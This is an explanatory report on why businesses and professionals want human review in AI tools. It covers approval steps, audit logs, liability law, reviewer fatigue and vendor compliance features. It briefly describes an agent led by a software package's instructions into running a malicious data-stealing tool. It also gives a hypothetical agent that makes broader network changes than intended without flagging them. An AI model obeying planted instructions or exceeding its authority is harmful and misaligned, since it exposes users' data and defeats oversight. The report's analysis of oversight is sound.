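# Business and professional demand for human review in AI tools

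## What review features are and who answers for AI errors

Human review of AI means that a person checks what an AI system has produced or is about to do. In commercial software, people do this through review features, the parts of an AI tool that let someone check, approve, correct or later reconstruct the tool's work. Examples include a button that a manager must press before a bank transfer goes through, a link from a sentence in a legal brief to the judgment it cites, and a log of which employee accepted a draft and when.

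Review features matter more as AI tools move from writing text to taking actions. An agent is an AI system that acts through other software, for example by running commands, sending messages, updating records or moving money. The vendor is the company that makes such a tool, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. Businesses and licensed professionals have reasons to want review that private users mostly lack, because customers can sue them, courts can sanction them and auditors can ask for their records. Everyday talk of a "human in the loop" blurs some distinctions, which makes it hard to judge how far these reasons shape what vendors build and how buyers use it.

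### Sorting review features by when they act

Auditors already sort controls by when they act. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rulebook for federal managers, separates preventive controls, which aim to avoid an unwanted event, from detective controls, which find and correct it afterwards. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are effective against fraud and improper payments and are generally more cost-efficient.

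Review features in AI tools depend on whether the tool produces actions, which take effect by themselves, or outputs (a draft, a diagnosis, a list of cases), which have no effect until somebody relies on them. An approval step comes before an action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision, and resumes according to what the reviewer chose. Before an output is used, a verification feature checks it against a source, or a named person signs it off. The software has already finished by then, so it doesn't need to pause. Afterwards, an audit trail provides a stored record of who asked for what, what the AI did and who approved it. Reviewers can also use sampling, in which someone inspects a share of past cases.

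Researchers also classify oversight in other ways. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a person *in* the loop is necessary for the system to produce a result, while a person *on* the loop is outside the normal chain of events but can override it. An approval step puts someone in the loop, and a weekly check of the logs puts them on the loop, with a delay. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that software developers supervise their agents in four ways. They set limits on what an agent may do and draft a plan with it before it starts, then watch it live and review the result. A limit such as a spending cap is not quite review, because it works whether or not anyone is watching, but it determines how much is left to review.

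### One supplier payment

In an invented example, a furniture maker uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. An email arrives from what looks like its timber supplier, with an invoice for £18,400 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent reads the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and drafts a payment to the new account.

First, a verification feature checks the output by comparing the draft with the company's records. It might find that the amount matches the purchase order and the supplier exists, but the account number differs from the one on file. Software is good at such comparisons, and GAO says automated controls "tend to be more reliable" because they are less affected by human error. But the comparison cannot show whether the supplier really changed banks. Somebody has to confirm that by calling the supplier at the number in the company's files, not the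 one in the email.

The approval step comes next, just before the money leaves. Its usefulness depends heavily on what the screen shows. A reviewer asked "Pay the timber supplier £18,400?" will say yes, since the company does owe that sum, but might not if the screen also showed that the account was first seen this morning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects to the bare "allow this action?" prompt because the person cannot see what authority they are lending. It also rejects a single consent screen at the start of a workflow as a form of oversight, because it gives nobody the means to intervene later. More detail does not necessarily solve the problem. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level detail, while an operator who sees every step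 may miss the important one among hundreds. They also write that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible is notifying the user, not giving them control.

Suppose the clerk approves the payment. The audit trail now holds the email, the figures the agent extracted, the draft, the clerk's name and the time. This record won't bring the money back, but it may let the company ring its bank within the hour, search for other payments to the same account, and later explain to an auditor what happened. Sampling is weaker protection. A controller who inspects 30 of the month's 600 payments at random has a one-in-twenty chance of picking this one, and by then the money has probably left the account.

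Real products come close to this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts the entry. An "agent supervisor" reviews the email, helps when the agent cannot identify the supplier, and confirms or changes the details. If the agent creates a record for a new supplier, the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Microsoft explains that companies usually call back to approve suppliers and their bank accounts, and that in many places they must do so to pass an audit. Several review steps are compulsory in the preview, but Microsoft intends to make them optional in time. According to Microsoft's *FAQs Payables Agent*, the agent works autonomously only until it has a draft invoice ready for approval, well before any payment is sent.

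For larger sums, IBM has announced a joint system with Auth0, an identity-software company, and Yubico, a maker of hardware security keys. When an agent proposes a high-risk action, the system sends a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" to the authorised person, who taps a physical key to accept. The tap proves cryptographically that a particular person authorised the transfer, but it doesn't make that person more likely to notice a wrong account number. It mostly provides assurance value, meaning that the buyer can show a review took place, whether or not the review caught anything.

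Much of this demand is older than AI. Ordinary payment software, such as that described in Sage Intacct's *Approve or decline a payment*, already holds payments until an approver with the right level or spending limit accepts them, and some requests need several approvers. Under GAO's standards, managers should likewise divide authority, custody and accounting among different people where they can. A vendor that sells an agent to a finance department faces these expectations, but probably far fewer of them when selling to a marketing team, which is a reason not to generalise from payments to other uses.

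*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Developers would build the means for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers would choose the mix of oversight that suits their work. Developers could also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The furniture maker would still have to decide which payments the agent should stop for, because the vendor cannot make that decision for it.

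### Who answers when the payment goes wrong

The money has gone to a fraudster, and the real timber supplier still wants its £18,400. The furniture maker will ordinarily have to pay again. The AI agent can't be liable because AI has no legal personality in English law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. The loss therefore falls on a person or company, which could be the vendor, the deployer or an outside accountant who signed off the payment run. A contract between them will often allocate the risk. Where there is no contract, the law of negligence often determines who bears the loss, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

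Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and thereby caused a loss. California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a software company skips recommended tests of a navigation system for self-driving cars. The system misreads a road closure and accelerates, and the car hits a pedestrian. The company owed a duty to make a reasonably safe product and breached it by not testing. The accident would not have happened without that breach, and the harm was foreseeable because roads do close. The company could still argue that the carmaker shares the fault for leaving out a manual override. This argument matters for review features because the absence of a human control can itself be evidence of carelessness.

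California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Baker Botts, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers both vendors and deployers. The legislative history includes an objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, that the bill would create strict liability (liability without fault) and remove arguments about foreseeability and user error. The enacted text answers most of this objection, since a defendant can still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

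English law reaches a similar result without a new statute. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body of lawyers, published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which judges are likely to consult although it does not bind them. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's conclusions that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not foresee, and that businesses cannot disown false information because a chatbot produced it. Liability therefore tends to fall on those who deploy the tools, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains how. An employer is not vicariously liable for an AI tool, because vicarious liability means answering for another legal person, but it can be liable for an employee who misuses one. Some duties are also "non-delegable", such as a hospital's duty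 to treat patients safely, so the hospital is likely to be liable for harm an AI tool causes even if it used the tool carefully.

Sources disagree about whether the existing rules are adequate. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability no longer works for agents, since a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce and a user cannot predict how an agent will carry out a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the matter open, noting that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The Taskforce considers the difficulties no different in kind from those courts already handle. The Taskforce seems right about cases like the diverted payment, because invoice fraud is a familiar hazard whatever tool prepared the payment. *Acting with AI* has the stronger point where several parties contributed to an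 unusual chain of events and a court must divide the fault. Its proposed remedy relies on the interaction log as the main evidence, which gives every party a reason to want an audit trail, though a party that expects the log to count against it may also have a reason to avoid one.

Licensed professionals such as lawyers, doctors, accountants and architects can also be liable for professional negligence, which is the failure to work with reasonable skill and care. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce as saying that what counts as reasonable is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Courts will take expert evidence on it. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the Taskforce's view that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs will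 probably be negligent. A solicitor who never suggests an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a very large set of documents might also be negligent.

The long-standing duty to supervise originally applied to people; a senior lawyer, for example, is responsible for how a junior's work is checked. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies the profession's existing rules to generative AI. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists supervisory responsibility among those rules, along with competence, confidentiality and candour towards courts. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required varies. LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) quotes it as saying that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives good reason to trust it. But *Competence and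 the Lawyer's Use of GenAI*, from the law firm Joseph, Hollander & Craft, warns that too little checking could breach the duty of competence.

A breach of that kind can lead to professional discipline, which works differently from a lawsuit. A regulator can bring the case even if no client lost money, and the penalty (a reprimand, suspension or loss of licence) falls on the individual. An employer can pay damages on someone's behalf but cannot restore their licence.

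Liability is not always a reason for more review, though. Mishcon de Reya reports that, for defamation, the Taskforce thinks a company is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI-written statement if it manually reviews the output before publication. A cautious lawyer could read that as a reason not to review the text.

### The buyer and the user

At the furniture maker, the buyer is the finance director, who signs the contract for the agent and thinks about fraud losses and the annual audit. The user is an accounts clerk, who clicks "approve" and has forty payments to clear before lunch. Microsoft's product also separates these roles, with an administrator who sets the agent's permissions and designated supervisors who do the reviewing. Zhu and Cai distinguish the principal, who grants an agent its authority, from the operator, who approves or monitors on the principal's behalf. They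 also distinguish both from the people affected, who may be neither, like the unpaid timber supplier.

When one person buys an AI tool and another uses it, the buyer wants the protection of human review, but the user has to spend time on it. The user may also lack the authority to object. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that companies put a human in the loop without giving that person real authority, and that reviewers won't stop a process if they are penalized for it. A solo lawyer, by contrast, chooses the tool, checks its work and answers to the bar for the result.

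### Wanting review, paying for it, doing it

A buyer can say it wants human review, pay for it, and carry it out, and evidence of one is often mistaken for evidence of the others. TechTarget cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years and 21% say they have a mature model for governing them. Both figures are self-reported. They suggest that many firms know their controls are unfinished, but they don't show how many have bought an approval step or how many employees read what they approve. IBM's announcement is evidence about supply, since it shows that three companies believe somebody will pay for proof of authorisation.

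Cognizant, an IT services company, provides an example closer to actual use. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that the company's internal agents are designed so that people must sign off on the transactions the agents initiate, based on legal, regulatory or ethical criteria. This is the company's own account, and Hodjat adds that Cognizant is loosening supervision of more processes as its trust in the agents grows.

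Even a mandatory sign-off does not show how carefully the reviewer checked the work. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, distinguishes in the same article between a person who reasons actively about the work and one who looks at outputs and clicks approve. Zhu and Cai want evaluators to measure whether reviewers detect problems, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how heavy the mental load is and whether the system recovers. They warn against relying on the mere presence of an approval button. The furniture maker could pay extra for the version with an approval step and meet its own tender's demand for human oversight of every payment, even if its reviewer approved forty payments in a row at three-second intervals.

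## Three views of what business demand achieves

People disagree about how often a paid-for approval step ends in careless clicking, and about what business demand does to AI products more generally. The market view is that buyers who can be sued or audited will pay for review, so vendors have a reason to build it well. The formality view is that those buyers mostly want a record and a named person to blame, so the review they get is a formality. The automation view is that software checks protect buyers better than tired people do, and that people should save their attention for plans and finished results. Most people who argue for one of these views sell something that fits it.

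### Review as a selling point

Vendors have a commercial reason to remove interruptions. A tool that keeps asking permission feels slower than one that doesn't, and a private user can switch to a rival in minutes. According to the market view, business customers press vendors to keep the interruptions because the person who signs the contract also has to answer for the errors.

G2's *Bounded Autonomy* makes this case to software vendors, who also buy G2's commissioned research. It draws on interviews with 303 business professionals about how far they let AI act alone. Of these, 54% named risk and liability as the main limit, while only 5% named technical capability alone. For sensitive work, 77% required human approval. Because purchases now go through legal and security departments, G2 advises vendors to build approval gates, review queues and adjustable levels of autonomy, and to present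 oversight as "a headline capability, not a limitation to apologize for". It also suggests charging more for product tiers with compliance and monitoring features.

The percentages warrant some caution because interviews lasted between 4 and 32 minutes, an AI system analysed the transcripts, and some of the results conflict. In its advice to vendors, G2 says 42% of firms let agents run core workflows unsupervised, but in its findings 42% is the share who think autonomous agents are still years away from core workflows. The broad result, that these buyers worry more about liability than capability, is probably more reliable than any single figure.

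Some sellers argue that approval makes more automation possible. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at the security-key maker Yubico writes that cautious companies keep agents on low-value tasks because they cannot prove who authorised what, and that they would hand over more valuable work if they could. If so, a vendor would want a strong approval step even if users complained about it, because it would open a larger market. The article gives no evidence of how much work companies hold back for this reason. The promised benefit is also mainly assurance value.

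Buyers can also pay for safety in a broader sense. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is winning large business customers with the help of its emphasis on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that this positioning assures corporate buyers that Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors' (Fortune, 2026). That is a vendor's account of its own success. A reputation for safer models is also different from a review feature, since a buyer might choose a safer model in order to check it less.

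Mike Kazmier, head of AI at Banyan Software, which buys and runs business software companies, sees no chance that enterprises will let AI run entirely on its own. He told TechTarget that agents are like very intelligent five-year-olds who will occasionally run in front of a car. He said that at Banyan a person remains responsible for whatever the AI produces.

The main economic objection is that checking may become too expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while verifying the result gets more expensive because feedback arrives late and few experts can judge the work. Firms then have an incentive to deploy without verifying, and hidden risks build up. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many firms behave this way, but it describes an incentive that business demand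 for human review would have to overcome.

Vendors could respond by making review less work. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026), an independent researcher, ran six document tasks typical of financial services on four families of models. When a tool gave plain answers, a reviewer had to check all of them because there was no way to tell which were doubtful. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the model also recheck its own work reduced the share only to 44%. This took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 configurations.

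Ahuja used synthetic documents for four of the six tasks, and real ones are messier, so buyers should expect smaller savings. Still, a hurried user and a nervous finance director could both want review features such as citations and accurate confidence scores. The market view is most likely to hold for these features, because the vendor doesn't have to choose between the two customers.

### Review as a formality

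The formality view's best-known idea comes from accidents that had little to do with office software. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can land on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Elish was then at Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, and the preprint record also lists Google as an affiliation. Unlike most people in this debate, she was not selling a review product or an alternative to one.

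During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring blockage.

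The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, were in a position closer to that of someone supervising an AI agent. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, then, only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong. A US regulation also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

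Her nearest parallel to an approval button is Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers "sign off" by clicking the turn signal before the car changed lanes by itself. The click would take almost no effort but would leave the driver responsible for the manoeuvre.

Elish does not claim that this happens everywhere. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Blame went to the software and the manufacturer, partly because months of inquiry had passed before the accidents became widely known, and partly because the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, not legal liability, and she allows that operators may end up taking the blame by accident. Her cases therefore don't establish that companies buy review to have someone to blame,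 and the formality view needs separate evidence for that.

Others have applied her idea to current AI products. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends medicines the patient should not take. A nurse, now the human in the loop, gets the blame for missing the error, while the chatbot's provider disclaims responsibility for downstream harm. The AI adviser Dan Leiva told TechTarget that companies say "human-in-the-loop" the way they say "sign this form", when nobody reads the form.

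Review can also become a formality without anyone wanting it to. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If a firm produces 600 documents a month and each needs ten minutes, proper review takes 100 hours. A reviewer with 50 hours can check half of them properly or rush through them all, but remains answerable for all 600. The paper gives the example of patent examiners. When a promotion cuts their time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

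A firm has trouble telling when rushed reviewers miss errors, because it learns about errors mainly from those reviewers. If volume doubles and the reviewers start skimming, they may log fewer corrections per document, and a manager could easily conclude that the AI has improved.

### Automated checks in place of approvals

Proponents of the automation view also start from reviewer fatigue, and conclude that vendors should ask reviewers fewer questions. The most detailed statement of this view is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier (a model trained to sort actions into safe and unsafe) checks each action instead. It is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

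According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. This contrast is the best argument for moving people's attention away from permission prompts, since it suggests that they use judgement when a question warrants it. The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. In a controlled test by Anthropic, the classifier stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid testers stopped 13.6%.

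Anthropic's argument is partly about output. It says that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), although people who choose the mode may differ from those who don't. One team at Adobe has agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and engineers then review the finished pull requests. Anthropic has a clear interest in customers letting its agent run for longer, but it still tells them to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

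Nispel, a technology chief at Extreme Networks, which sells networking products, worries in *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval becomes "a ritual without meaning". He imagines two companies whose agents repair a network fault overnight, with a person reading the logs in the morning. The first agent worked within fixed limits and left a record of its reasoning. The second made three further changes that were broader than anyone intended, and its constraints did not require it to flag them. Both companies had a person reviewing the work, but preparation done beforehand protected the first. Extreme Networks' *Beyond Human in the Loop* adds that the most common approval in software development is for access to the files under analysis, and that people usually give it at once.

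Scale is another argument for the automation view. SAS (2025), which sells analytics software, expects useful agents to run hundreds or thousands of times a day on tasks too complex for their overseers to understand, sometimes faster than a person can react. An approval step can't help much if nobody has time to use it. Bain, a consulting firm, calls automated controls the most effective kind because a company can embed them in its systems. Neither company's claim shows how well a particular automated check works.

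Some critics of constant approval also distrust classifiers. Willison (2026), a software developer whose blog takes sponsorship, agrees that Anthropic's auto mode beats asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. In his example, an agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some files with a second tool, which is malicious and steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop that, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter that also sells sponsorship, recommends combining classifiers, which sometimes misjudge, with fixed technical limits, which produce the same result every time.

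### The buyer's calculation

A simple inequality makes it easier to see what each view assumes. For a single action or output, review pays for the buyer when

p × L × c + A > r

Here p is the chance of a serious error, and L is the buyer's loss from such an error. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the reviewer stops. A is the assurance value of having the review on record, and r is the cost of the review.

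In an invented case, p is 1%, L is $20,000, c is 60% and r is $25. The expected saving is 0.01 × 20,000 × 0.6, or $120, so review saves nearly five times what it costs, even if A is zero. People who hold the market view have something like this case in mind.

Now suppose that nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people, perhaps customers who never find out what went wrong or can't afford to sue. L drops to $2,000 and the buyer's saving to $12, so review no longer pays. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save the buyer only $20. Review would still prevent $120 of expected loss, but $108 of that would have fallen on others. With these numbers, the buyer has to bear a little over a fifth of the loss before review is worth $25.

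If the buyer still bears a tenth of the loss, but each recorded review also has an assurance value of $30 because it satisfies an auditor or keeps a demanding client, the benefit is $42 and the buyer now pays for review. If the reviewer approves everything unread, c is zero, but the $30 still exceeds the $25 cost, so a large A can sustain a market for review that catches no errors.

The incentive gets worse if careless review is cheaper. Careful review leaves this buyer $17 better off ($42 minus $25), while a quick click that costs $1 and produces the same record leaves the buyer $29 better off. If the buyer bore the whole $20,000 loss, careful review would leave the buyer $125 better off, compared with $29 for the quick click. So the formality view requires only that most of the loss falls on others and that the auditor or client can't tell a careful review from a quick click, not that buyers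 are cynical. An auditor who planted errors and counted how many the reviewers found would make the quick click much less attractive.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule, without A, for software that reads figures from financial documents. Review is worthwhile only if its cost plus the expected loss from remaining errors is less than the expected loss from accepting the output unreviewed. With the first set of invented numbers, review costs $25 and leaves an expected loss of $80, compared with $200 without review. It therefore saves $95, the same as $120 minus $25. The paper's version can also count mistakes that reviewers introduce, which a simple catch rate leaves out. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every field in a document, because a wrong account number costs far more than a misspelt description.

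The cost r includes more than the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the delay to other work waiting for the same person, so a draft that is normally worth checking may not be when the queue is long. The catch rate also depends on how much time the reviewer spends. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counts each line lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. When the researchers gave these figures to an AI model acting as reviewer, it nearly always checked everything or nothing, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. A buyer may do better with a short check aimed at the riskiest line.

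Running an automated check first lowers p for the person who reviews afterwards. If software stops 80% of serious errors in the invented case, only 0.2% of outputs still contain one. A person who catches 60% of those saves the buyer an average of $24 per output, just under the $25 the review costs. This illustrates the automation view, but it assumes that people catch the same share of the leftover errors as of errors in general. They might do much worse if the errors the software misses are also hard for people to spot, or much better if people notice things the software can't detect.

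### Where the views part

The three views give different answers on four points.

1. What buyers require. In a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, 85% of executives said their companies have some human approval or oversight of AI work, and 26% said people approve every action that it is feasible to review. These answers fit the market view and the formality view equally well. Contracts and tenders could separate them, since a buyer who wants errors caught should ask how well the review works, while one who wants a record will be content with a log and a signature. A buyer persuaded by the automation view would accept a tested software check instead.

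2. Where losses fall. The market view needs the buyer to bear a substantial part of the loss, or to be able to push it back onto a vendor who can then improve the product. If contracts, insurance or the sheer difficulty of suing leave most of it with customers, then even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay for careful review.

3. Whether demand survives without legal pressure. There is some reason to think it would, as 93% of the people G2 interviewed had seen AI automation fail, and a company that has lost money that way doesn't need a statute to make it careful. Anthropic also gave enterprise administrators time to review auto mode before making it their default and let them switch it off, which looks more like a response to customers than to a regulator. On the formality view, though, much of the demand would disappear along with the audit, because the record would have lost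 its value.

4. Whether people catch errors that automated checks miss. A person who catches only what the software would have caught anyway adds cost and, at best, a signature. But some errors don't show in the material the software examines. In the diverted timber payment, the software could flag an unfamiliar bank account, but somebody still had to ring the supplier.

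## What business buyers require and what they use

A company usually buys an AI tool in stages, and different people ask questions at each one. If the furniture maker wants an agent for supplier invoices, its IT staff first send the vendor a security questionnaire, a long list of standard questions such as where the vendor stores data, which of its employees can see it and how users sign in. Lawyers then read the vendor's terms to find out who pays for errors, whether the vendor may train its models on the company's data and how long it keeps that data.

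Buyers then run a pilot, a small-scale trial. Among the business professionals G2 interviewed, 72% said they build trust in AI through pilots and tests before a wider rollout, and some compare the AI's work side by side with what people produce. Buyers can also use a pilot to measure a catch rate with little effort, by planting a few false invoices. Many tools never get past the pilot stage. According to Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a pilot can run on clean data in an isolated system, while full use typically needs security reviews, compliance checks and monitoring, and a three-month project can stretch to 18 months.

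The contract then fixes the price and any controls the buyer negotiated, and the buyer's next good chance to ask for more is at renewal. For Okta's *Survey* (2026), the research firm AlphaSights questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. Okta, which sells identity software, emphasises that 98% will consider controls over AI agents at renewal. But only 17% called those controls a significant requirement, while 59% expected them to have a strong positive influence and 22% a moderate one. For most of these buyers, a product without agent controls is at a disadvantage but can still be renewed.

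### What each control lets a reviewer do

With single sign-on, employees log in through the company's own identity system, so a reviewer can be fairly confident that the name beside an action belongs to the person who took it. The company can also cut off a departing employee's access everywhere at once. Role permissions set what each person or agent may do, so a company can stop the clerk who enters a new supplier from also approving the first payment. Central administration settings apply one choice to everybody, such as blocking a connection to outside email or preventing a coding agent from running without approval.

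Other controls help after something has gone wrong. Reviewers can use an audit log to look back as far as its retention period allows. Compliance staff can use a data-export interface to pull records in bulk into their own software, search across all employees, and compare the results with network logs. Okta advises vendors to tie each log entry to a particular agent and the user who started it, rather than to the anonymous service accounts that agents often use. Without that link, the furniture maker might learn that "the invoice system" changed a bank account but not whose request led to it.

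None of these controls shows a reviewer whether the new account is genuine. They help most with questions of access and responsibility, which also make up most of a security questionnaire.

### What one vendor records

Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes the log export available to organisations on Claude's Enterprise plan. An owner presses a button and receives a link to a file covering the past 180 days. Each row has nine fields: the time, the person, the type of event, details of the event, the thing affected, the IP address, the device, the program used and the mobile platform. The events include sign-ins, invitations, changes to single sign-on, file uploads and the creation or deletion of conversations.

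The export identifies chats only by a code and leaves out their content. The events it lists do not include anyone checking, correcting or approving an output. If the accounts clerk asked Claude to compare an invoice with a purchase order, the log could record that the clerk uploaded a file at 10:14 and started a conversation at 10:15, but not what Claude answered or what the clerk did in response.

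A compliance team needs a different interface, the Compliance API, to see content. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes an activity feed, which keeps events for six years, and separate access to chats, files and transcripts of agent sessions. The feed covers much more than the audit-log export. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists about 645 event types, including a user viewing a chat, an administrator approving a connection that staff have requested, and an Anthropic employee accessing customer data.

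A "viewed" event is weak proof of review. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* says these events depend on how each app loads its content, so they are a poor guide to whether anyone read the chat. Transcripts are more useful because they contain the user's prompts, the model's answers and the agent's use of other software, but they omit the model's reasoning and any images. Transcripts of sessions on users' own machines also omit the data attached to citations, which could matter if an employee accepted an answer because of the source it cited.

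The interface does not capture transcripts of Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. A company that runs only some of its sessions on these platforms may therefore have a detailed record of the rest, but it has to build its own record of the cloud sessions.

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has the log that comes closest to recording review. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the system logs whether each permission decision was an acceptance or a rejection, whether a person or a preset rule made it, the time, and the user's email address. An auditor could therefore spot a clerk who approved forty payments at three-second intervals, but the listed fields don't include what the approval screen displayed.

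Cowork sends these events only if an administrator has set up somewhere to receive them. By default, they also leave out the text of prompts and the details of each action, so the auditor would see that the clerk approved using a payment tool but not the account number. Claude Code has similar defaults, according to a separate Anthropic page also called *Monitoring*. Administrators can lock where its logs go, but a developer can still switch off a log stream unless the administrator locks that setting too.

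Another gap arises because the activity feed starts only when the customer first turns on the Compliance API, and earlier activity can't be added later. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a training page, therefore instructs administrators to set up recording before staff get access. That advice is easy to miss during a pilot. A company that tries the tool in March and turns on recording in June will have no activity feed for the months when its staff were still learning how the tool goes wrong.

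### Records to keep and data to delete

An auditor may want to see a conversation years later, but a privacy officer has good reasons to delete it within weeks. European data-protection law prohibits companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. Stored chats can also leak, and the other side in a lawsuit can demand them.

Anthropic keeps activity events for six years, while the customer's own policy determines how long chats and files last. The default is indefinite, but a user can delete a chat sooner. The interface then still lists the chat and when it was deleted but can no longer return its content, so the customer can prove only that the conversation took place. For organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, transcripts of sessions on users' own machines last only 30 days. Anthropic advises customers who must preserve evidence for a lawsuit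 to copy chats into their own archive as they go.

Under zero data retention, the strictest arrangement, the vendor processes a prompt, returns an answer and stores neither. Anthropic's compliance interface has no transcripts of local sessions under such terms, so a customer that wants a record has to log them itself. The customer then controls the record but also takes on the privacy risk, since its archive can leak and a court can order the customer to hand it over.

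A court order can override a vendor's promise to delete data, as happened with ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, in late 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's work without proper compensation. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs so that the newspaper could look for copyright violations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI would normally have removed deleted chats within 30 days. The law firm Duane Morris explains in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* that the court considered even short-lived data potentially critical evidence once a lawsuit begins, and thought it too early to judge whether the burden of keeping the logs was disproportionate.

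OpenAI, a party to the lawsuit, calls the demand an overreach in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). According to OpenAI, the order covered individual subscribers, the Team plan for smaller groups, and companies that built on its API without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover Enterprise customers, whom the court excluded at a hearing on 27 May, or API customers with zero retention. A software firm that used the ordinary API and had promised its own clients deletion within 30 days could no longer be sure of keeping that promise. Willison predicted that paying API customers might well move to another vendor for this reason.

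OpenAI's broad duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI would keep the older data, except what came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. For a buyer, a contractual retention period therefore describes what the vendor does when no court order requires otherwise. Customers with zero retention had firmer protection because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

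### Records and access before approvals

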